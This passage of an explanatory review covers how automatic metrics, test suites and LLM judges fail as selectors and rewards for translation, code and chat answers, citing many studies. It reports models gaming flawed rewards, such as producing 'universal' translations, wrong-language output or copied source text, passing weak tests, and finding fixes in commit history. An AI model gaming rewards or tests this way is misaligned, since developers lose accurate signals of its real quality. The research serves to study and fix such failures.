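The formula for best-of-n selection, ρ × σ × kₙ, would predict this, since any positive within-input correlation ρ gives some gain over a random candidate. For 20 candidates, kₙ is about 1.87, so a metric with a correlation of only 0.3 would raise quality by more than half a standard deviation.

However, a random candidate is too easy a baseline. Without a metric, a developer would normally use greedy decoding, which takes the most probable next word at each step and usually produces a better translation than a random sample. If greedy output is better by half a standard deviation, a metric used to choose among 20 samples needs a correlation above 0.5/1.87 = 0.27 to beat it. Selection is therefore most likely to help when the samples vary a lot in quality and the metric can detect the errors that distinguish them. It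 is least likely to help when the model's default output is excellent, or when the remaining errors are in names and numbers.

### What happens to the scores

It is hard to tell from metrics whether selection has helped in a particular case. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) studied what they call metric interference, which arises when developers use the same metric, or a related one, both to shape a system's outputs and to evaluate them. Their main experiment used Tower-v2-7B, a language model specialised in translation, to generate 20 candidate Chinese translations of each English source text in WMT's 2023 test set. MBR then selected a candidate for each text using one of four metrics.

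| Selected by | COMET | BLEURT | MetricX (lower is better) | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No metric (greedy) | 87.22 | 72.89 | 1.40 | 43.23 | 44.46 |
| COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 1.30 | 39.75 | 40.21 |
| BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 1.29 | 38.91 | 39.14 |
| chrF | 87.15 | 72.78 | 1.42 | 43.45 | 43.97 |
| BLEU | 87.17 | 72.79 | 1.43 | 42.99 | 44.34 |

Selecting by COMET raised COMET by more than a point. Between ordinary systems, a difference of that size would mean that people preferred the higher-scoring system more than 90% of the time. Here, BLEURT fell slightly, and chrF and BLEU fell by about four points. Selecting by BLEURT raised BLEURT and lowered COMET. But in the other three language directions, the trained metrics rose or fell together.

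The drop in chrF doesn't show that the translations got worse. Freitag and colleagues' human evaluators preferred translations that BLEU scored lower, and chrF shares BLEU's bias against unusual wording. Selecting translations by chrF also worked poorly, since MBR with chrF or BLEU rarely improved scores on any metric. Selecting by BLEU produced slightly lower BLEU scores than greedy decoding.

Pombal and colleagues then looked at individual translations. They first compared a larger Tower model with the smaller one, both without metric selection, and COMET and chrF agreed on the direction of change for more than 70% of segments. When they compared the smaller model with and without COMET selection, agreement dropped to about 63%, and for about 33% of segments COMET went up while chrF went down. The distortion extended to segments where chrF did not change at all, for which COMET still tended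 to rise.

The usual precaution, selecting with one metric and evaluating with another, doesn't help much if the two are related. Selecting by BLEURT also inflated COMET scores relative to chrF, though less than selecting by COMET did. BLEURT and COMET scores correlate at 0.75. Many trained metrics start from similar language models and learn from the same WMT ratings, so they are likely to share mistakes.

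Pombal and colleagues' most important test compared COMET with human scores on WMT's 2024 English-to-Chinese data. They compared each of two systems, GPT-4 and a Tower system that had used COMET for MBR, with four systems that had not used COMET. A given COMET advantage corresponded to a smaller advantage in human scores for the Tower system than for GPT-4. GPT-4 and Tower differ in other ways, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of selection as well as the first one. But the contest results point the same way, since automatic metrics ranked the Tower system first in all 11 language pairs and human evaluators did not.

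LLM judges have the same problem. Selecting Chinese-to-English translations with Prometheus 2, an open model built for judging, raised the average Prometheus 2 score from 3.54 to 4.06 but lowered COMET from 81.58 to 80.78 and chrF from 49.80 to 46.99.

Using a metric to choose training data caused fewer problems. Pombal and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma 2B, on 80,000 examples from a pool of 10 million, chosen either at random or by one of three reference-free metrics. Each metric gave its highest score to the model trained on its own choices. However, filtering with CometKiwi improved scores on every metric, including chrF, from 24.36 to 26.57. By every metric, therefore, filtering was better than random choice, but the scores could not show which metric made the best filter.

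### Correcting an inflated score

Pombal and colleagues also propose a correction called MINTADJUST. It trains a random forest, an average of many small decision trees, to predict a translation's COMET score from its scores on other metrics. The training requires translations that no metric has influenced, but no human ratings. MINTADJUST then replaces the real COMET score of each translation from the COMET-selected system with the predicted score.

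They tested the method on the 2024 contest, comparing the Tower system first with every other system and then with only three strong ones (GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro). The system-level figures are soft pairwise accuracy, and the segment-level figures are the share of pairs that a scorer orders the same way people did.

| Scorer | Systems, all pairs | Systems, strong pairs | Segments, all pairs | Segments, strong pairs |
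|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 | 0.455 | 0.433 |
| xCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 | 0.497 | 0.451 |
| COMET, uncorrected | 0.828 | 0.678 | 0.496 | 0.446 |
| MINTADJUST | 0.828 | 0.685 | 0.496 | 0.455 |

On average, the correction made no visible difference over all pairs and a small difference against the strong systems. It was somewhat more consistent across languages. Another version, which learned from all the other systems and used only reference-based metrics, reached 0.866 for systems, but that was the best of 18 combinations. Averaging the same metrics' rescaled scores for each translation reached 0.846, so most of the improvement came from the choice of metrics.

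The uncorrected COMET scores were about as accurate as xCOMET's, even though COMET had chosen the translations, so switching to another trained metric would have gained nothing. A developer who wants to know whether COMET selection has improved a system would do better to ask people to compare a few hundred pairs of translations without telling them which ones COMET selected.

Where that is too expensive, the evaluator should at least be of a different kind. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), CometKiwi and xCOMET scores for Czech-to-German paragraphs correlated at 0.71, while xCOMET's correlations with two LLM judges were 0.40 and 0.44. But a low correlation, such as the near-zero one between xCOMET and GPT-4.1 for English to Bhojpuri, may just mean that one of the scorers is bad.

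Lavie and colleagues found further signs that LLM judges and trained metrics react differently. When they left out the systems that might have optimised for metrics, COMET's agreement with human rankings rose, while agreement for chrF and GPT-4.1 changed by less than 0.01. Agreement rose most, from 0.572 to 0.684, for a sentinel metric that takes only the translation as input. A plausible reason is that optimising for a metric makes translations look better on their own without improving their accuracy as much.

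That independence disappears once a judge helps shape the systems it grades. TransRubric averages scores from two models, one of them DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. In *Hy-MT3*, the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash came first on general translation under TransRubric, almost two points ahead of the next model. With a different judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it came fourth. The model may translate well, but a preference for its own style could also explain its higher rank under TransRubric.

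### From selecting to training

In the selection experiments, every candidate was a translation the model might have written anyway, but training can change what the model writes. Yan and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, trained translation models to raise their scores on various metrics. With BLEURT, they found "universal" translations, which score highly whatever the reference is. People had preferred BLEURT's selections to ordinary output, so the metric was useful for choosing among plausible translations, but training led the model to absurd ones that BLEURT had never learned to give low scores.

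Developers now use newer metrics as rewards in reinforcement learning and run into similar failures. In *Translation with Thought* (2026), a reward from the COMET family stayed high during training while BLEU fell rapidly. In this case the fall in BLEU did indicate worse translations, because the model had begun to write vague paraphrases and copy words from the source. A reward that combined BLEU and COMET raised both scores, which is encouraging, but neither metric is independent evidence of quality once it is part of the reward.

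Translations in the wrong language are another common result. In *MO-GRPO* (2025), a model trained with ordinary GRPO on two rewards was asked to translate into Chinese and failed to answer in Chinese 68.7% of the time. Rescaling the rewards so that neither dominated reduced this to 5.6%.

Such an obvious error can score well because many metrics hardly check the output language. In the 2025 contest, some systems wrote Serbian in the Latin alphabet when the task called for Cyrillic. Lavie and colleagues tested how well scorers identified catastrophic translations, those that people had rated below 10 out of 100. For Serbian, a second human rater achieved an F1 of 86%, compared with 73% for Claude 4, 42% for COMET-22 and 17% for chrF. They chose the best cut-off for each scorer on the same data, so the automatic scorers would probably do worse in practice.

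In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in MetricX. They wanted to use its reference-free version as a training reward for languages with few human translations. MetricX scores run from −25 to 0, where 0 is best. In one example, the model was supposed to translate an English sentence about gymnastics into Chinese. A Korean translation scored −2.36, an English paraphrase −3.08, and a Chinese translation with an invented clause about athletes concentrating on training −2.05. When they trained the model with MetricX as the only reward, it learned to just repeat the source in some language directions.

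Their remedy adds two checks. If a language-identification program finds that the output is in the wrong language, the reward is −25. Otherwise it is

reward = MetricX + 20 × alignment

where alignment is an F1 score for how many words in the source and the translation have a counterpart in the other text. Omitted content lowers the recall, and invented content lowers the precision.

They trained three models with this reward. For LLaMAX3-8B, the average MetricX score over the tested languages improved from −7.42 to −5.40. This is weak evidence on its own because the training also used MetricX, although without the references used in the evaluation. The other two measures give stronger evidence. spBLEU rose from 17.27 to 19.49, and the average mark from Gemini 3 Flash, which was not used in the reward, rose from 57.25 to 67.03. The gains were smaller for Qwen3-8B, whose spBLEU rose from 13.75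 to 14.25 on average but fell slightly for translation into English.

Liu and colleagues also tried using the reward only for selection. They sampled 32 translations of each sentence, kept the one with the highest reward and trained LLaMAX3-8B to imitate it. This raised spBLEU to 18.82, achieving about 70% of the improvement from reinforcement learning.

Tencent's developers found that a good quality metric was not enough on its own. According to the *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025), they combined the metric xCOMET with scores from an LLM judge and added a reward for translating key terms correctly. They also had to penalise repetition, because their models tended to repeat themselves in the later stages of training.

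## Code: text overlap and test suites as verdicts on one program

Researchers at first graded much generated code with BLEU and other metrics borrowed from translation, even though a program, unlike a translation, can be run to check whether it is right.

### Comparing code as text

Suppose a function should return the largest number in a list, and the reference solution is `return max(xs)`. `return min(xs)` differs from it by one word and is wrong for almost any list. `return sorted(xs)[-1]` is correct but shares less text with the reference, so an overlap metric gives the wrong program a higher score.

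Chen and colleagues computed BLEU scores for Codex's solutions to HumanEval. For four random problems, they plotted the scores of correct and wrong programs separately, and the two distributions overlapped heavily. Wrong programs often scored higher than correct ones, so BLEU is a poor way to choose among attempts at one problem.

Overlap metrics could reliably compare models only when the models' scores were far enough apart. In *Out of the BLEU*, Evtikhiev and colleagues (2022) had developers rate generated code from 0 to 4 and checked six metrics against the ratings. On short Python answers to Stack Overflow questions, no metric reliably predicted which of two models people would rate higher unless the scores differed by at least five points out of 100. On code for cards in the game Hearthstone, two points were enough. These thresholds are rough because the study had only five real models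 for the first dataset and two for the second. The rest were copies with some outputs replaced by better or worse ones.

The study didn't test the metrics on single pieces of code, since a stable rating requires about 15 grades per piece and the developers had supplied only four or five. But in one of its examples, a model asked to join a list of strings wrote a line that didn't join them and still got a BLEU score of 48.

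Chen and colleagues argued for tests over text matching, because text matching can't allow for all the different programs that do the same thing, and because developers already judge code by testing it. Evtikhiev and colleagues replied that somebody has to write tests for every new kind of task, and that a test suite gives a nearly correct program the same zero as a useless one. Benchmark builders have since addressed the first objection by reusing tests that developers of existing software projects wrote for a different purpose.

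### What a pass is worth

A test suite can rank models well and still mislabel many single programs. Take a suite that accepts every correct program and 10% of wrong ones. If a model solves a share p of its attempts, then

pass rate = p + 0.1(1 − p)

share of passing programs that are correct = p / (p + 0.1(1 − p))

| Attempts solved | Pass rate | Passing programs that are correct |
|---|---|---|
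| 50% | 55% | 91% |
| 20% | 28% | 71% |
| 10% | 19% | 53% |
| 2% | 12% | 17% |

The pass rate always rises with p, so the suite ranks the models correctly. But a pass is much weaker evidence that a program is correct when the model rarely succeeds. This also applies to one model on tasks of different difficulty. If a model makes equal numbers of attempts at easy tasks, where it solves 80%, and hard tasks, where it solves 2%, then 83% of its false passes come from the hard tasks.

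This matters a lot for training, because developers particularly want a model to learn from tasks it can barely do. At a success rate of 2%, about five out of six rewards go to wrong programs. For 90% of the rewarded programs to be correct, the suite could accept only about one in 440 wrong programs.

The same problem affects a developer who samples programs until one passes the tests. The selected program will be correct 17% of the time, whether it takes three attempts or three thousand. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) shows that false passes limit the accuracy of this method however much computing power is available. The paper also reports that weaker models produced more false passes on HumanEval and on MBPP, another set of short Python problems. When wrong programs were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten.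 A likely reason is that easy tasks produce a pass early, so most of the later attempts go to hard tasks, where a pass is weak evidence that the program is correct.

The ranking can also be wrong if false-pass rates differ between models. A model that is correct in 30% of attempts, with 5% of its wrong programs passing the tests, gets a pass rate of 33.5%, while one that is correct in 28%, with 10% of its wrong programs passing, gets 35.2%.

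Adding tests lowers the false-pass rate but can also reject correct programs. On one training task in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), extra tests cut the false-pass rate from 20.28% to 3.00% but also cut the share of correct solutions that passed from 100% to 80.52%. If 2% of a model's attempts are correct, that would raise the share of passing programs that are correct from 9% to 35%, so the tradeoff looks worthwhile for that task. On two other tasks, the new tests used inputs outside the specification and rejected correct code that mishandled them.

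### Patches that pass the tests

SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark built from 12 open-source Python projects, has the best-studied tests for larger tasks. A model reads an issue, usually a bug report, and writes a patch, a change to the project's code. Hidden tests from the original human fix then check whether the patch solves the issue and breaks nothing else. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that engineers screened in 2024.

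*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests for about half of these tasks, targeting code that the old tests never ran and mistakes that they missed. The new tests rejected about one in five of the patches from the top 30 agents that had passed the old tests. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place. In *UTBoost* (2025), a smaller set of extra tests and a corrected reading of the test results changed 11 of 45 places on the leaderboard. Before the correction, the top two systems scored 55% and 54.2%, close enough that a few wrong verdicts could swap them.

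A patch can also fix the reported bug but break something else. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) attributes the errors in 36.4% of the certainly incorrect patches to faulty extra changes.

In March 2026, METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, published a study comparing the tests with the judgement of people who maintain the software. Four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests (proposed code changes), 265 of which had passed the tests. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each one, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

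They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided every merge rate by 0.68, so a raw rate of 34% becomes an adjusted rate of 50%. On average, the adjusted merge rate was 24 percentage points below the pass rate, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Even after this adjustment, about half of the passing patches would not have been merged.

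The maintainers also turned down working patches for poor style or for ignoring a project's conventions, so the 24-point gap doesn't measure how often the tests accept wrong code. METR also warns against reading the gap as a limit on what the models can do. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers normally revise their work after a review, and better prompting might fix many of the problems the maintainers raised. The maintainers worked without the usual automatic checks, and some may have recognised the human patches. The study covered 95 of the 500 tasks, and its newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

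METR found weak evidence that merge rates were rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than pass rates, but the result depended on which models it included. It still considers benchmarks useful for comparing models. For a developer who wants to merge patches automatically, though, such a large gap between pass and merge rates is a good reason not to rely on a pass alone.

### Two audits of broken tasks

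Tests can also reject correct code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports on 138 tasks that the company's o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that weren't in the issue. One test file imported a function named `get_annotation`, so any patch that used another name failed. In 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that wasn't requested in the issue. For example, one human patch fixed three bugs in a mathematics library, but only one of them was described in the task.

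The audited tasks were the hard ones, so 59.4% does not estimate the fault rate of the whole benchmark. But the faulty tasks make up at least about 16% of the 500. METR's maintainers reviewed 31 patches for 27 issues that had failed the tests, and found a valid patch for only one issue. That is a small sample, and a test that requires an unmentioned function name does not produce a wrong verdict when the patch is bad anyway.

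Some models still passed the faulty tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its reasoning showed that it recalled a parameter from the project's release notes that the tests required but the task didn't mention. Passing such tasks is better evidence of exposure to the project during training than of skill, so a ranking based on them favours the models with the most exposure.

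OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, but withdrew the recommendation within five months, on 8 July 2026 according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision, which left 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the public tasks). Five engineers per task reviewed the same set and counted 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall.

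The defects fall into four groups, which cause different errors.

| Defect | Error | Effect on a ranking | Effect on a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests too strict | False failures | Favours models that guess or remember the original code | Rewards arbitrary details, or nothing |
| Missing instructions | False failures | Favours models that guess or remember the requirement | Rewards guessing, or nothing |
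| Tests too weak | False passes | Inflates scores, sometimes unevenly | Rewards wrong or incomplete programs |
| Misleading instructions | Mostly false failures | Penalises models that follow them | Rewards ignoring them |

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example of misleading instructions. The task specified a single space but the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail.

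Weak tests may be more common than the audit suggests. The engineers chose them as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. But OpenAI's filter drew on records of failed attempts, which are more likely to reveal a test that is too strict than one that is too lenient. The blog post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a Claude-assisted audit of 100 randomly drawn tasks, in which weak tests were the most common fault. In one task, users should have been able to register without an email address, but both tests supplied one. Another test required a wrong answer because the project's own code had a bug at the time.

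The best models passed 80.3% of SWE-Bench Pro. If 27% to 34% of the tasks are broken, then at least 8 to 14 points of that score come from broken tasks. Weak tests, lucky guesses or copying may explain some of those passes. According to The Decoder, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its coding index because some models found the correct solution in a project's commit history, the record of past changes to its code. When the firm replaced it with another test, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8. This shows how much a ranking of close competitors can depend on one set of tests, though it doesn't prove that the old ranking was wrong, because the new test may favour Codex for other reasons.

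### Training with random and repeated errors

In reinforcement learning, the effect of a wrong verdict depends on whether it is repeated. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP with corrupted test results. In their main experiment, they sometimes swapped passes and failures for a whole group of attempts at one problem, redrawing the errors each time the problem came up.

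If A is the correct training signal for a group and p the chance of a reversal, the average signal is

(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A

At p = 0.2, the average signal points in the same direction as the correct one but is only 60% as strong. In the experiment, 20% noise lowered the score on held-out problems by less than one point, although the confidence interval includes a drop of almost three. Reversing single attempts lowered scores more than reversing whole groups. At a noise rate of 10%, the best score was 0.864 with single attempts reversed, 0.891 with whole groups reversed, and 0.900 without noise, but the 0.864 is based on only two runs.

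According to a summary by other researchers, the theory in *Rate or Fate?* (2026) says that when test errors are random, learning depends on the gap between the share of correct programs that pass and the share of wrong programs that pass. Errors in real tests aren't random, because a test that accepts a wrong program will accept it every time it appears. Plesner and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't cover these repeated errors.

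Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied real blind spots in a test suite. MBPP has about three tests per problem, and an extended version has about 105. Zhang trained copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 problems, rewarding some copies with the original tests and the others with the extended ones. The original tests inflated the reward by 8.37 points, but the two groups ended only 0.20 points apart on held-out problems. Close to half of the rewarded programs that failed the extended tests were definitely wrong. The rest were not clearly wrong, and the extended tests may have been faulty in those cases.

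False passes were as common at the start of training as at the end, and the untrained model already wrote the same wrong programs, so the model had apparently not learned to exploit the tests. This is reassuring only for small models, short problems and 400 training steps. A check that needs little compute also predicted, before training, which problems would produce false passes. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. The counts had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the false passes later rewarded during training.

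Other experiments found more damage. In *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), accuracy on held-out problems dropped suddenly midway through training after the developers mixed in problems with weak tests. When they mixed in problems whose tests might reject correct code, the model stopped improving too early. The weakly tested problems came from unfiltered collections, which may have had other faults. *Klear-CodeTest* (2025) reports better results from training with newly generated tests than with the original ones, but the two training sets didn't necessarily contain the same problems.

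### Faulty tests in a real training set

The most detailed evidence comes from SWE-Gym, a widely used collection of training tasks built in the same way as SWE-bench. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used two language models to look for tests that might reject a correct fix. To confirm a suspicion, an agent had to write a reasonable alternative fix and show that it failed the test. Of 2,001 tasks, 55% had such a test. The true share may be somewhat lower, because two of the researchers checked 45 suspicious requirements without seeing the models' verdicts and both agreed that 33 were unjustified.

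Wrong patches also passed. Even on tasks that remained after the audit, 26% of the passing patches broke something that had worked before. The two models did not both rate a further 37% as correct.

False failures affect training differently depending on whether any attempt succeeds, because a GRPO group in which every attempt fails provides no learning signal. In a sample of 512 original tasks, 74% of those the untrained model never solved had a test that rejected correct fixes. These tasks wasted computing time but had almost no effect on what the model learned. On one of them, 30 of 40 training attempts did what the issue asked and received no reward, while the only rewarded attempt also added a feature the issue hadn't mentioned.

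The tasks that the model sometimes solved did more harm. About 20% of them had such a test, and those tasks supplied almost a fifth of the groups that provided a learning signal. One issue asked for a warning about an outdated feature without specifying the text. In one group of eight attempts, every patch added a warning, but only two passed, and both had reproduced the original developers' sentence, so training rewarded the wording.

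A common precaution is to drop every task that the model never solves. This removes many faulty tasks but keeps the faulty ones that shape the model's behaviour. To compare the two remedies, Zhang and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on sets of 512 tasks, with three runs per set.

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 57.2 | 53.8 |
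| Original | 60.2 | 53.5 |
| Original, without never-solved tasks | 61.3 | 51.4 |
| Audited | 62.6 | 56.2 |
| Audited, with extra tests | 62.6 | 57.3 |

The audited tasks gave better results than the original ones on both benchmarks, by 2.4 and 2.7 points. Dropping the never-solved tasks did not give the same improvement. The results of individual runs overlapped on each benchmark, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. But every run on audited tasks had a larger average gain across the two benchmarks than any run on original tasks.

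The extra tests in the last row, aimed at false passes, caught only about a quarter of them. On the tasks that had these tests, the reward during training fell by about 13 points, yet the model trained with them passed them barely more often than a model trained without them. The benchmark scores can't show whether it wrote fewer wrong patches that pass, because the benchmarks' own tests also let such patches pass. The reward during training is also a poor guide, since it was highest for the set without never-solved tasks, and the model trained on that set did worst on SWE-Bench Pro.

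### Learned verifiers that select equally well

Some developers judge an attempt with a model, either alongside tests or instead of them. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained such models to read the full record of an agent's work and output "yes" or "no" for whether the agent had solved the issue. The score is the probability of "yes" relative to "no".

Two of their early verifiers were almost equally good at best-of-n selection, raising the share of solved tasks by 4.7 and 4.5 points. But when they were used as training rewards, the policy improved smoothly with the first, while training with the second became unstable and collapsed.

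In an invented example, two verifiers score the same four attempts, and training reinforces each attempt according to how far its score is above or below the group's average.

| Attempt | First verifier | Difference from average | Second verifier | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.9 | +0.60 | 0.9 | +0.25 |
| Wrong | 0.1 | −0.20 | 0.8 | +0.15 |
| Wrong | 0.1 | −0.20 | 0.8 | +0.15 |
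| Wrong | 0.1 | −0.20 | 0.1 | −0.55 |

Both verifiers give the correct attempt the highest score, so both select it. But training uses all the scores, so the second verifier also reinforces two wrong attempts, which together get more reinforcement than the correct one.

Shum and colleagues explain the collapse with two other measures. The better verifier had an AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen successful attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one, that was 0.095 higher. Calibration error, the average gap between the scores and the actual success rates, was about three times as large for the worse verifier.

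The explanation is plausible, but it is based on two verifiers. The standard AUC calculation also pools attempts at all 500 tasks, so recognising easy tasks raises a verifier's AUC without helping it compare attempts at the same task. Calibration has a similar limitation, since overrating every attempt at a task by the same amount doesn't affect training that compares scores within a group. An AUC computed separately for each task would better reflect how useful a verifier is for this training.

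The final verifier, SWE-RM, did well in both uses. Choosing among 32 attempts, it raised the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved by one model from 51.6% to 62.0%. For training, Shum and colleagues added its score to a reward based on tests, with these results after reinforcement learning:

| Reward | SWE-bench Live | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4 | 35.7 | 32.5 |
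| SWE-RM only | 20.4 | 33.0 | 31.3 |
| Tests only | 20.0 | 33.3 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated verifier | 12.0 | 21.0 | 15.0 |

On SWE-bench Verified, the combined reward reached 54.8%, compared with 51.8% for tests alone. The verifier can distinguish between two failed attempts, which a pass-or-fail result can't. But it still depends on tests, because Shum and colleagues labelled its training examples by running the projects' tests. It therefore learned to count wrong patches that pass the tests as successes, and SWE-bench Verified also counts them as successes.

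## LLM judges choosing the best of several answers

Most questions people ask a chatbot come without tests or a reference answer, so developers who sample several answers often use an LLM judge to pick the best one. Much of the evidence for trusting these judges comes from a different task, ranking the models that wrote the answers.

### How well judges rank systems

Gera and colleagues compared 48 judge configurations, and the best one's ranking of systems had a tau of 0.83 with the human ranking. If there were no ties, it ordered about 92% of system pairs the same way people did. It used Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, to rate each response on a five-step scale from "Very Bad" to "Very Good". GPT-4o reached 0.82, and so did a reward model with only 8 billion parameters. The way the prompt asked for a verdict mattered nearly as much as the choice of model. Most LLMs ranked systems better when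 they scored each response separately than when they compared it with a response from a fixed older model.

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* that agreement with human preferences drops sharply when the systems being ranked perform similarly, and that a judge's accuracy at picking the best output doesn't always match its usefulness for ranking systems. Gera and colleagues saw the same mismatch when they compared their results with RewardBench, which tests whether a judge prefers the better response in a pair. They suspect that overfitting explains some of the mismatch, since developers of reward models try to do well on RewardBench.

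Judges that ranked systems well also tended to exaggerate the differences between them. When people preferred the stronger of two systems about 80% of the time, Llama-3.1-405B usually preferred it more than 90% of the time. Gera and colleagues suggest that judges may recognise strong systems by superficial features of their responses, though noise in the human votes could also explain the pattern. Such features would help a judge rank systems but would help little in choosing among several answers from one model.

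### Five judges and 4,000 votes

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) used the same data to measure agreement on single verdicts and on systems. Han and Kim fixed their hypotheses before collecting the main results. Five LLMs judged 4,000 "battles" from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see two anonymous answers to their question and vote for the better one. Each judge compared every pair in both orders, and if it picked a different system the second time, the verdict counted as a tie.

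For single verdicts, Han and Kim used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 is what chance would produce, and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Judge | Kappa, single verdicts | Tau, nine systems | System pairs reversed (of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.302 | 0.889 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.266 | 0.889 | 2 |
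| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.217 | 0.667 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 0.667 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.052 | 0.167 | 15 |

Han and Kim had predicted a median kappa below 0.6 and a median tau above 0.8. The medians were 0.217 and 0.667, so the judges disagreed with many individual votes, as predicted, but ranked the systems less well than expected. GPT-6 Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may explain its poor result.

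A ranking of nine systems can't show whether a judge's disagreements with voters are random or systematic. Han and Kim simulated judges that had the same tie and agreement rates as the real ones but disagreed with voters at random. For all five judges, the real tau fell within the range that covered 95% of the simulations.

Random disagreement between a judge and voters narrows the gap between two systems, and a small sample can then reverse their order. Each pair of systems had about 120 battles. If voters prefer A in 60% of them and a judge agrees with the voter 60% of the time, the judge will put B ahead about a third of the time. Fitting one ranking to all the pairs reduces this noise. But with only 36 pairs, a few reversals change tau a lot, so either bad luck or bias can produce a low value.

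Grouping the battles by the company that built each system gives samples large enough to reveal bias. On a scale of 0 to 100, Claude Opus 5.5 scored Anthropic's systems 10 points higher than voters did and other companies' systems 7 points lower on average. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored Anthropic's systems 10 points lower than voters did, so favoring the judge's own provider doesn't fully explain the bias.

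The low kappas understate the judges' reliability. Han and Kim had excluded tied votes, so every tie from a judge counted as a disagreement, and each reference judgement was only one user's vote. On 22 of the 23 system pairs with a clear human preference, Haiku and Flash-Lite reliably reproduced that preference with 25 verdicts. On eight of those pairs, it took at least 50 human votes to do the same. Where these two judges shared the voters' overall preference, their verdicts were therefore less noisy than individual votes.

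### What GPT-5's choices achieved

The Arena battles compare answers from different systems and don't require a judge to choose among several candidates. Landesberg tested this kind of choice directly, using 5,000 prompts, also from Chatbot Arena, with four serious answers each. Two answers came from Llama-3.3-70B with the same instructions, one from the same model with different instructions, and one from the larger Llama-405B. GPT-5 scored each answer from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared the scores with reference labels from an earlier evaluation.

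GPT-5's recovery was only 21% (95% interval 19% to 23%), despite a pooled correlation of 0.47. It chose the best answer for 31.6% of prompts, compared with about 25% for random choice.

About 0.41 of the pooled correlation came from agreement about which prompts had good answers overall, and only 0.06 came from the order of answers to the same prompt. Doubling GPT-5's within-input correlation to 0.53 would have raised the pooled correlation only to 0.53. If the actual within-input correlation had been negative but the same size, the pooled correlation would still have been 0.35.

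GPT-5's many ties made the choices worse. For 99% of prompts, at least two answers tied for the top score, so most choices depended partly on chance.

Landesberg also ran five other judges on 500 of the prompts.

| Judge | Pooled correlation | Within-input correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
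| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

Recovery was always within six points of the within-input correlation, close to the simple model in which the two are equal. The pooled correlation ranked the five judges correctly, so it was useful for choosing a judge, but it overestimated recovery by 11 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 did much better than GPT-5, so a poor result for one model is weak evidence about its successor.

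The reference labels behind these results are only proxies for quality, so Landesberg repeated the analysis on 512 mathematics problems with 32 answers each, labelled as correct or incorrect. Differences between problems accounted for only 30% of the variance in these labels, compared with 81% for differences between prompts in the main test, so agreement about difficulty could raise the pooled correlation less. The pooled correlation was 0.38, and the correlation within problems was 0.30. Recovery was 30%, which shows that it can be low even when the labels aren't subjective.

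### Why easy comparisons make a judge look better

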